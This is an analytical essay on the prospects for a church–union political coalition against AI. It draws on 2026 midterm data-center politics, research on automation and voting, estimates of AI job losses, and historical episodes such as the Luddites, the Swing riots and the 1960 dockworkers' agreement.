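A coalition of churches and unions can't take credit for the local victories. Ohio had 21 of Lundry's 47 measures, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Tim Burga, president of the Ohio AFL-CIO, defends data centers as a source of "good union jobs." Many of the residents who defeated developers at the polls were voting against work that union members wanted.

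### Candidates against the server farm

Democrats who took a hard line on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new approvals. Abbott had declared a year earlier that Texas would be a global center for AI data centers, but he ordered his own pause on construction shortly before the election, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In Ohio's Senate race, Brown ran ads calling Republican Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio," and an August memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck.

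Other races make the pattern less clear. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who had courted data centers for years, imposed new limits in August after his Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. Shapiro won the race. In Wyoming, Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after running ads that promised to "stop data centers." Both parties bought ads mentioning data centers, and campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on them by early September, according to NPR's count in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

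When both candidates oppose data centers, the election result can't show how much voters cared about the issue. Dave Vorland, who compared ad data with election results, found that Democrats whose ads emphasized data centers tended to do worse than other Democrats. That may be because their opponents took the same position. Campaigns also tend to try new themes in districts they expect to lose, which would produce the same pattern even if the ads helped.

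Politicians have to act before anyone can measure these effects, so their beliefs about them matter a lot. Governors who think data centers could end their careers will restrict them, as Abbott and Shapiro both did. Neither has faced comparable pressure over automated firing or companion chatbots.

### What the campaign money bought

The AI industry and its critics both funded super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts their spending at $72.3 million by November 6, with $27.9 million spent by industry-aligned groups and $44.4 million by groups that favor regulation. It's a little surprising that the industry was outspent, given how much richer it is.

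The main industry network, Leading the Future, wants a single federal AI law that would preempt state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. The network announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, so it may well have money left. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the network and its allies were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

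AI super PACs lost most of the races in which they backed Republicans, including their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Tomorrow Together, which supports candidates who favor regulating AI and data centers, won all six races it entered. Guardrails Alliance, a similar group, targeted five candidates, and all of them lost.

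Little of this can be credited to the money. Democrats won both chambers easily, with victories in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, so any group that mostly opposed Republicans would have had an excellent record in 2026, whatever it said about AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, although the Center favors regulation and would benefit from a stronger claim.

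By contrast, Bores lost the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that makes frontier AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Some of its advertising attacked his earlier job at Palantir, whose software immigration authorities use, instead of his views on AI. That choice suggests the network's strategists didn't expect Democratic voters to object to AI regulation.

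It's hard to say how much the industry's spending hurt Bores. The safe Democratic seat in Manhattan attracted strong candidates, including Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, and Bores would have had a difficult race even without any outside money. The attacks also made him much better known. But a legislator thinking about sponsoring a similar bill might notice only that Bores sponsored one, faced a well-funded campaign and lost. November probably weakened that lesson, at least for Democrats.

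### Was it a data center election?

Christian Britschgi thinks opposition to data centers moved votes. Writing in the libertarian magazine Reason the day after the vote, he cited the ballot measures and the exit polls, in which a majority called data centers a crucial or major factor. Only 3% of voters had named data centers as the top issue in an NBC poll before the election, but he argued that nobody would have named them in 2024, and that the cost of living, which many more people named, includes the electricity bills that voters blame on data centers. Britschgi likes data centers and regrets the result, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain his view.

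Despite its title, Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, suggests only that Republican ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to the party's losses. It cites an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed local data centers, including 52% of Republicans. The survey shows that Democrats could campaign on the issue, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

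Transformer's editor disagrees with Britschgi. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and the ballot measures. The exit polls fit this view better. Most voters who opposed data centers chose Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed them and still voted overwhelmingly Republican (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). Views of Trump are also enough to explain much of the result. In July, 42% of voters described their midterm vote as a vote against him, and 22% as a vote for him (Pew Research Center (2026)).

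Hashim seems right about most races, but Britschgi has a point about close ones. If data centers led even one voter in a hundred to switch, they moved margins by two points, which is enough to decide a few seats in a year with this many competitive races. A good test would compare the swing in counties where companies had proposed data centers with the swing in similar counties where they hadn't.

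### Bills and land, or work and dignity?

Most opposition to data centers is about living near one and paying for its electricity. When TrueDot asked what worried voters most, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said strain on the power grid and 13% said water use, while 15% said harms from AI itself. OpenAI has a clear interest in that ranking, since a company can fix a complaint about electricity more easily than one about its product. But university researchers found something similar in the August survey. When people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life, such as noise or ugly buildings.

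There are some signs of deeper objections. Mills reports that people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works." They apparently meant this as a criticism, although a building with few workers puts little strain on local roads and schools. A factory of the same size would also use power and spoil the view, but it would employ their neighbors. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years training and going into debt for careers that AI might eliminate. They were worried about displacement and some of the loss of meaning that Catholic critics describe, but they were talking about AI at work, not data center construction.

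TrueDot also found that 28% of voters said the feeling that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, later overturned four rezonings by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. The project was no longer much of a threat, so many of them were presumably objecting to the council that had approved it without them. Religious and labor critics make a similar complaint about software that fires people without a hearing, and this shared complaint may be the easiest way to connect the two causes.

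But the remedies are quite different. Developers could satisfy most of the neighbors by paying for their own power and water and giving towns a vote, but this would do nothing for a clerk whose job the new data center made unnecessary.

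## Does losing work to machines change people's politics?

Workers whose jobs are vulnerable to machines vote differently from other workers, mostly by shifting toward nationalist candidates who promise to restrict trade and immigration. A wave of AI layoffs could therefore change election results without helping churches and unions pass rules on AI. Most of the evidence concerns industrial robots, which spread through factories from the early 1990s, so it is uncertain how far it applies to chatbots and office work.

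### Measuring exposure to robots

Researchers can't simply ask voters what they do for a living. A worker who lost a factory job to a robot and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would seem to have a safe occupation, since few robots clean restaurants. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, avoided this problem by estimating which job each person would probably have held before the robots arrived. They built the measure in four steps:

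1. They used labor surveys from the early 1990s to estimate how age, sex, education and region predicted a person's occupation in each country.
2. They applied those patterns to about 100,000 Western Europeans in later surveys, which gave each person a probability of holding each job in the older economy.
3. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do that job, and added up the results to get the person's vulnerability.
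4. They multiplied vulnerability by the percentage growth in the country's robots over the two years before an election.

Here is an example with invented numbers for two voters in the same country:

| Job in the early 1990s | Automation score | Chance for a man without a degree | Chance for a woman with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | 0.9 | 60% | 10% |
| Shop assistant | 0.6 | 30% | 20% |
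| Teacher | 0.1 | 10% | 70% |
| Vulnerability | | 0.73 | 0.28 |

If the number of robots in the country grew by 10%, the man's exposure would be 0.073 and the woman's 0.028. That difference would make him about 2.5 percentage points more likely than her to vote for a radical-right party, according to the 2019 paper's main estimate.

Simply comparing exposure and votes could still mislead. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and contented voters tend to stay with mainstream parties, so the comparison could hide a political effect of robots. Strong local unions might also affect both robot purchases and votes. To avoid these problems, the researchers predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in other countries. A French election doesn't cause German carmakers to buy robots, so the adoption trends the two countries share should mostly reflect better and cheaper technology.

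The method, called an instrumental variable, works only if foreign robots affect French voters through French robots alone. That isn't guaranteed, because German robots might also make German cars cheaper and hurt a French car town through imports. This is less worrying because the published version of the research, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that the result held after controlling for globalization.

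They estimated a large effect. Bocconi University, where the three work, reports that radical-right voting was 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, when average support was only about 5%. The 2019 paper also compared regions, using the industries each had specialized in before robots arrived. Radical-right parties won 1.8 points more of the vote in regions that were one standard deviation more exposed.

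The regional result is more convincing, because the individual measure is built from age, sex and education, which predict radical-right voting for many other reasons. When Anelli and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for occupation and social values, the estimated effect shrank by about a quarter.

The left gained much less than the radical right. In the 2019 paper, voters exposed to automation moved away from mainstream left parties that favored trade, and their support for protectionist left parties didn't clearly change. *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022) reports that the published version did find gains for the radical left, but significantly smaller ones than for the radical right.

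### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots decided the 2016 US presidential election. For each local labor market, they multiplied the share of workers in each industry by that industry's growth in robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015, then summed the results. They compared these totals with the change in the Republican vote from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties.

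Republicans gained about 1.3 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The gap falls to about 0.4 points with controls for demographics, manufacturing, trade and state. It rises to about 0.9 in the researchers' preferred estimate, which uses each area's industries in 1980 instead of its recent ones.

By that estimate, Trump would have lost Michigan if exposure to robots had grown 10% less. If it had grown 95% less, he would also have lost Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have won the election. The Clinton victory is a fragile result because it depends on Pennsylvania, which flips by only a hundredth of a point. With the smaller 0.4-point estimate, only Michigan would flip and Trump would still have won.

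Frey and colleagues also tried using European robot adoption to isolate the effect of robots, but in their fuller models it predicted American adoption too poorly to be useful. Their preferred method relies on American robot purchases, so it can't rule out the influence of national trends in particular industries. Robots probably helped Trump, but this evidence isn't strong enough to be confident that they decided the election.

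### Why the anger goes elsewhere

Trump barely mentioned technology in his 2016 campaign. He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of them lost to automation, but he blamed their loss on trade and immigration. Voters who had lost work to robots could therefore support him without having any view about automation.

Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer, who reviewed this research in 2022, concluded that voters may blame the wrong cause for economic change, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*. Those voters then support policies that don't fit the problem. If a factory in Ohio has replaced its welders with robots, a tariff might bring more production to the state, but robots would do most of the added work.

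In some experiments, people turn against imports or immigrants even when they know that technology caused the job losses. In work that Anelli and colleagues cite, Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people wanted protection from imports even after job losses caused by technology. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz asked people to choose which workers to lay off, and they chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. Those participants knew that the company was automating, so blaming the wrong cause can't fully explain their choices.

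In the three experiments of *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang tested whether telling people about the threat that automation posed to jobs would redirect their anger. Their views on trade and immigration didn't change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The Berkman Klein Center (2019) reports that they also didn't become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for future disruption. These results are discouraging for awareness campaigns, but reading about a threat has a much weaker effect than losing a job, and in 2019 most people had never used software that could do theirs.

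Politicians also have a harder time directing anger at machines than at imports. Tariffs seem to punish foreigners, but a rule against automation punishes a domestic company that nationalists may be proud of. Many Republicans see American AI companies as part of a race with China, which makes this problem worse for the coalition.

Unions could help by telling their members what is threatening their jobs and what to demand. Stanig told Dolan that he and his coauthors suspected the decline of unions was part of the reason workers turned right. Robots may have weakened unions. In a study of 15 European countries, Anelli and his coauthors found that union membership rates fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because employment moved into less unionized industries.

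Automation may also be shrinking churches. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues linked exposure to robots and AI with falling religiosity across countries, metropolitan areas and individual people. Most of their evidence is correlational, and richer places tend to buy more robots and be less religious, although the researchers controlled for wealth. If they are right, automation shrinks the religious and labor groups that the coalition needs while giving both more grievances.

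Hardship can also make people give up on politics. The Institute for the Future of Work summarizes research showing that fear of falling in status pushed voters toward the radical right, while voters already in hardship became more apathetic. A coalition against AI would also have to outvote the many workers who gain from new technology. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed British workers over time and found that those who benefited from digitalization became more likely to vote and to support the governing party.

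### Is AI different?

AI might be easier to blame than a welding robot, because most people have used a chatbot and can name the company that makes it. Experiments so far only partly support this.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced version of an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, while a control group read nothing. The pessimistic version raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points.

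The pessimistic statement didn't significantly change people's willingness to sign a petition, which was 45% in the control group. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced it by about 3 percentage points. Only about 3% of all participants actually signed a petition on Change.org, and more than half of those chose the balanced petition. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

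The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad for this question, because churches and unions would use the pessimistic message, which didn't reduce mobilization. A single statement from an invented politician is also a poor substitute for months of hearing from a pastor or shop steward. Still, the study shows that people can easily agree that AI threatens jobs without acting on it.

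Battiston and colleagues also describe two studies with contrasting results. Sophie Borwein and colleagues found that candidates gained less by promising to protect workers from automation and AI than by promising to protect them from offshoring. Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model doing the task they did most often at work. The videos affected support for restrictions such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Seeing software do their own work seems to focus people's attention on the software more than general warnings do.

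An older survey, *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022), found a similar pattern. Most respondents viewed new workplace technology positively and didn't want to slow it. Those who worried about it did want to slow it, but they showed little extra demand for compensation. This suggests that worry about technology would help a coalition seeking rules on AI more than one seeking a universal income.

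Using AI can have the opposite effect on people's attitudes from watching it. In a British experiment with 1,041 adults, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found that trying generative AI made people more positive about it and no more worried about their jobs, though it also increased their support for progressive social policy.

*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports that workers in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right, using surveys from 26 European countries. But those surveys ended in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and the paper measured exposure by comparing patents with job tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a translator or junior programmer will vote after losing work to a language model.

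In experiments in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, Magistro and Lee-Whiting found that information about the costs and benefits of automation barely changed people's policy preferences, but it did change whether they thought a company's decision to automate was fair. Churches and unions are used to arguing about fairness, and a story about one unfair dismissal might help them more than a forecast of mass unemployment.

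### Losing the pay or losing the work

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) tried to separate what people get from work besides money. He surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where he also works. Across the four countries, he classed 33% of workers as mainly attached to the work itself, 26% to pay and benefits, 23% to the community and 17% to status. Americans were the most likely to put pay and benefits first, at 38%.

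Jacobs then asked workers what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income before they would quit voluntarily. His theory is that someone who loses a job needs their old pay plus something for the lost purpose, company and status. As his theory predicts, about one in five workers refused to quit even for 120% of their salary. But most would have left for their full salary or less. The median was 70% for workers who cared mainly about pay and 80% for those attached to the work itself. The typical worker apparently values free time more than whatever meaning they would lose, which weakens the argument that a check can't replace a job.

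Being replaced can feel different from choosing to quit. A clerk who leaves on a generous pension may feel lucky, while one whose employer prefers software may feel worthless on the same income. Jacobs found some sign of this in people's politics. Workers who cared mainly about pay were generally the most negative about AI's political effects. But among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those who valued purpose, community or status showed the steepest increase in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is "rigged." These are correlations, and gloomy people may expect the worst from both AI and politics.

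If the pattern holds, money would calm some displaced workers and leave others angry. Religious leaders have more to say to the angry workers than unions do, but those workers' belief that the system is rigged could easily lead them to another nationalist candidate instead of an anti-AI coalition.

### How many jobs has AI taken?

Estimates of AI job losses vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the reasons American employers give for announced job cuts. Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 cuts in 2025, fewer than one in twenty of those announced. That is tiny next to the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting that sales are weak, or too low, because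 many employers give no reason.

Payroll records show a clearer effect on young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations were mostly unaffected.

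*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. The data ended in 2024, and Danish employers may have responded to AI more slowly than American ones. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) still called AI's overall effects "mixed" in a version dated March 2026. Companies now have much more capable models, so all these figures may understate current losses.

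Robots affected elections without displacing many people. The United States went from roughly 1.3 robots per thousand workers in 2009 to 1.7 in 2015, by the figures Frey and colleagues use. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional robot eliminated about six jobs in the local area. At that rate, the increase of 0.4 robots per thousand workers eliminated about 2.4 jobs per thousand, or some 350,000 nationwide. That is far more than employers have blamed on AI, but only about as many people as American employers lay off in a week. Robots were concentrated in a few closely contested industrial states, whereas AI's effects may be spread more thinly.

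If young workers bear most of the losses, many of them will never be hired. The European robot studies suggest that this can still change votes, since their measure includes people who would once have found factory jobs. But a law requiring human review of dismissals wouldn't help a graduate who can't find a first job, and a union can't easily recruit someone who has never had a job.

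## What did earlier movements against machines win?

Workers harmed by machines have sometimes blamed the machines rather than trade or immigrants. In England between 1811 and 1830, some attacked the machines, and in the United States in the 1960s, unions and intellectuals bargained and lobbied over automation. None of these efforts stopped a technology for good. A few won money or several years' delay, usually for one group of workers that employers feared or couldn't do without.

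### The Luddites

The Luddite movement began in Nottinghamshire in early 1811 among framework knitters, who made stockings on frames that many of them rented from employers. Knitting frames were already two centuries old, and the knitters accepted most of them but objected to the wide frames that employers used to make cheap, low-quality stockings. They also objected to falling rates, pay in goods instead of cash, and the use of workers who had never served an apprenticeship. At first they pulled essential wires out of the frames and left them in churches as leverage. When that failed, they smashed about 60 frames in one night in March. In November a group broke into an employer's house, destroyed the wide frames and left the standard ones alone.

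The historian Carl Griffin argues in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that machine breakers mostly opposed what machinery did to work and social relations, not innovation itself. By that account, the Nottinghamshire knitters resemble people who want to limit particular uses of AI. The Yorkshire croppers, who finished woolen cloth by hand, were closer to wanting a ban, because shearing frames did their whole job.

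Textile workers had tried lawful methods too. Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rules for the woolen trades in 1809, and a petition said to carry more than 130,000 signatures did not change the decision. Eric Hobsbawm points out in *The machine breakers* (1952) that once the attacks spread, the government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. In 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame breaking from 14 years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. A special court at York hanged 17 men in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

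Some Nottinghamshire employers agreed to restore the old rates, which calmed the county for a while, but others ignored the agreements and the attacks resumed. Repression then ended organized machine breaking in the cloth trades, and the big mills kept their machines. The Luddites had public sympathy. Officials and employers in Nottingham raised £2,000 for rewards, yet Hobsbawm writes that nobody in the county denounced a Luddite. But few of their sympathizers could vote, so Parliament could safely ignore them.

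### Captain Swing

Farm laborers had a stronger case that a machine was taking their living. Threshing by hand, which separated grain from chaff, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. On August 24, 1830, some two dozen men destroyed a threshing machine in a Kent hamlet after warning local farmers to stop using theirs. Over the following months, laborers across southern and eastern England broke machines, burned farm property, sent threatening letters signed "Swing," and demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief.

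The laborers had allies with interests of their own. Many small farmers offered support if the laborers would help them win lower tithes, the payments that supported the Church of England's clergy. This made the Church a target, and one machine breaker reportedly promised that "next year we will have a turn with the Parsons." Some magistrates advised farmers to give up their machines, until Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, told the magistrates that machines deserved the same legal protection as other property.

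The first court to try the rioters jailed them for four days, which encouraged laborers elsewhere. Later courts were far harsher. Across all the counties involved, they imprisoned 644 people, transported 505 and executed 19, according to the count Griffin cites.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest or just happened to be in places prone to it. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a machine, added machines listed in official farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

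That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot might not have bought a machine, and most machines were never mentioned in print. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable, the method behind the European robot studies. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on heavy English clay, so farmers on lighter soil bought more machines for reasons unrelated to their laborers' mood. Parishes on lighter soil had been no more riotous than others before 1830. By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

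That figure is too large to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so machines would have caused about 0.4 riots per parish, more than the actual average of 0.31. But the estimate is imprecise, and machines would still explain most of the riots if the true effect were half as big. People in wheat-growing areas may also have had other reasons to riot in 1830, such as the poor harvest. Threshing machines were probably a major cause, but it's hard to say how much of the unrest they explain.

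Farmers soon took back the wage increases they had granted, but in many districts threshing machines didn't return to general use until about 1840. Griffin considers this delay the movement's greatest success. Hobsbawm also thinks this was probably the most effective machine-breaking of all, but he doubts that anyone can separate the laborers' influence from the reluctance of farmers who had never much wanted the machines. The abstract of Caprettini and Voth's 2017 working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. The published article doesn't repeat that claim, so a delay of about ten years in some districts is the safer estimate.

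The riots may have changed politics more than farming. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, whom Caprettini and Voth cite, link the riots to the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more men but to hardly any farm laborers.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

Americans who worried about automation in the early 1960s got a lot of official attention without destroying machines. The 1962 Manpower Development and Training Act paid to retrain workers whose skills had become obsolete. In his March 1964 *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a national commission on automation, saying the country must make sure that progress didn't impose "too great a hardship on individual workers."

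Two weeks later, more than thirty academics, writers and activists sent Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin and the union leader Ralph Helstein. They predicted that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with fewer and fewer workers. They asked for public works, union representation for the unemployed and some government restraint on the use of new technology. They also wanted the government to guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right," a passage quoted in *To get the whole world out of bed*, a critical essay in Modern Age. Martin Luther King Jr. took up the memorandum's themes in his last Sunday sermon, in 1968. Johnson had already proposed the commission, so the memorandum can't have prompted it.

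The commission had 14 members, including three union leaders and several executives but no clergy. One executive, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission's purpose was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment," and falling unemployment did much to ease that fear. The rate was 5.0% in August 1964, when Johnson signed the law creating the commission, and 3.8% when it reported in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014).

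*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, blamed high unemployment on slow economic growth. The commission argued that technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, while growth determined how many people were out of work and for how long. It proposed a floor under family incomes, 14 years of free education, and public jobs for people nobody else would hire. The chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down" technology. The commission's union leaders added a comment asking for national economic planning.

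Congress never enacted a general income floor. President Nixon's version passed the House in 1970 and died in the Senate. The campaigners of 1964 had asked for an income floor for everyone, based on job losses that hadn't yet happened, and no particular group of workers could hold out for it.

### The dockworkers' bargain

West Coast dockworkers got much more by negotiating for themselves. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had built up rules that limited how much cargo a sling could carry, set the size of crews and sometimes made men handle the same cargo twice. In October 1960 it gave up most of these rules in an agreement with the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association. The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out the terms.

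Employers gained the right to change methods, bring in labor-saving machines and hire only the men an operation needed, as long as they kept a minimum crew for general cargo. They promised not to "speed up" the work, which the two sides defined as putting an onerous load on an individual worker. If the two sides disagreed about the crew size for a new method, the employer's number applied during arbitration, and the men kept working.

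In return the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million collected earlier, the fund came to $29 million, and it had two purposes:

- **A pay guarantee.** If new methods reduced the available work, the fund paid a dockworker for a set number of hours a week. It didn't cover a fall in work caused by a trade slump.
- **Extra benefits.** These included early pensions. The union and employers jointly controlled when they could make men retire early.

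The guarantee covered only men who were fully registered in 1960, "minus attrition," so the number it protected could only fall. It excluded newer men without full registration and anyone who joined the trade later. If the money ran short, everyone's guarantee shrank in proportion. A strike over the new rules would have reduced the fund by up to $13,650 a day.

The union eventually turned against the arrangement. In the talks of 1970 and 1971, it asked to abolish the fund and demanded a full week's work or pay and more control over container cargo. It went on strike in July 1971. Registered dockworkers have done very well since then, with full-time workers averaging $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). Employers like to publicize that figure, which leaves out the people who would have had jobs on the docks without the machines.

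The settlement would only partly satisfy the religious critics of AI. It protected men's incomes by paying them for hours they no longer worked, and Catholic critics say a similar approach is inadequate.

### How long did the delays last?

Machine breakers had bought time before the Luddites, and Griffin's history covers enough of these episodes for a rough comparison:

| Protest | Technology | What happened |
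|---|---|---|
| Lancashire, 1768–69 | First spinning jennies | Workers soon accepted them, because the growing cotton industry had other jobs |
| Somerset, 1776 and 1781 | Spinning jennies | Wide use waited until the late 1780s |
| Wiltshire, 1802 | Gig mills and shearing frames, which finished cloth | Most mill owners held off for several years |
| Southern and eastern England, 1830 | Threshing machines | In many districts, general use waited until about 1840 |

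Workers who delayed the arrival of machines sometimes lost their trade anyway. Hobsbawm repeats a report that fear of the Norwich weavers kept machines out of that city. Norwich is in East Anglia, where the cloth industry was in long decline by 1816 because mechanized Yorkshire mills could undersell it. Threshing was less exposed to distant competition because farmers had to get their grain threshed near where it grew.

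A few bans have lasted much longer, mostly on work that can't move. New Jersey has prohibited drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949, and Oregon had a similar rule from 1951 until 2023. Drivers can't easily go to another country for cheaper gas, so New Jersey still has attendants, whose jobs have disappeared almost everywhere else. East Coast dockworkers, whose current contract keeps its ban on full automation, have the same advantage because ships have to unload somewhere. These cases count against the idea that machines always replace workers eventually, though the dockworkers have to defend their ban whenever the contract expires.

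By this test, a state law on how employers treat workers should last longer than one that tries to keep AI out. An insurer can process claims with software running anywhere, so a state that barred it would risk the same outcome as Norwich. A state that required a person to review every firing would be closer to New Jersey, because the rule would apply to workers there wherever the software ran. The Teamsters also have a better chance than translators of winning a lasting halt, because driverless trucks have to use a state's roads.

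### More occupations, less time

The dockworkers' agreement depended on a list of registered workers, which let employers know who was covered, roughly what the guarantee would cost and who could stop the ships if they refused. AI, by contrast, affects parts of many occupations at once. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. Those estimates date from the time of GPT-4, and today's models can do much more. Nobody could list everyone affected, and few of those people could shut down an employer, so a broad movement would probably have to seek compensation from Congress, as the campaigners of 1964 did.

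Automating many occupations at once could also make people angrier. Caprettini and Voth found that the link between threshing machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where laborers could find other work. They treat this result as suggestive. If software takes over bookkeeping, customer service and routine legal work together, a displaced bookkeeper may find the obvious next jobs disappearing too. Jobs in nursing and the building trades would still be available, but they require training.

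The American Economic Association quotes Voth's lesson for today, which is to let technology raise productivity but "make sure that people don't lose out too much." Unions could accept that as a fair summary of the 1960 agreement. But the bargain works only if the technology goes ahead, so it offers nothing to people who want AI slowed for safety reasons.

A movement's speed may matter as much as its breadth. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, farmers adopted it quickly only after 1810, and the great riots came in 1830. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a movement that needs twenty years to organize could easily arrive after companies have rebuilt their offices around AI. Hobsbawm observed that employers usually brought in machines during good times, when opposition was weak because displaced workers could find other jobs. By the time a slump came, new workers were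 already running the machines, and the displaced workers had lost their power to bargain over them, though they could still break them.

The English precedents are probably too pessimistic in one respect, because clerks and programmers can vote, whereas most of the knitters and laborers had no part in electing Parliament. Clerks and programmers also have less reason to destroy property. But Americans in the 1960s had the vote, three union leaders on a national commission and a sympathetic president, and most of them still lost interest in the issue once unemployment fell below 4%.

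## When have churches and unions changed the law together?

Churches and unions have helped pass laws together several times, usually when one rule gave each of them something it already wanted. Sunday rest laws are the closest precedent for an AI coalition. Believers wanted people to be free to worship, workers wanted a day off, and closing shops on Sundays achieved both.

### Sunday closing in the United States

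The American colonies' Sunday laws were openly religious, and some colonies required church attendance. After the Civil War, businesses began to challenge these laws. In the late nineteenth century, unions joined with Sabbatarians, Christians who wanted strict Sunday observance, to keep a common day of rest, according to EBSCO's *Sunday closing laws*.

Churches and unions failed to get Congress to pass a national Sunday rest bill, which Senator Henry Blair of New Hampshire introduced in 1888. Wilbur Crafts, a minister who collected endorsements for the bill, counted one friendly letter from Cardinal James Gibbons as the support of 7.2 million Catholics. Adding up the memberships of groups that sign letters about AI could overstate support in the same way.

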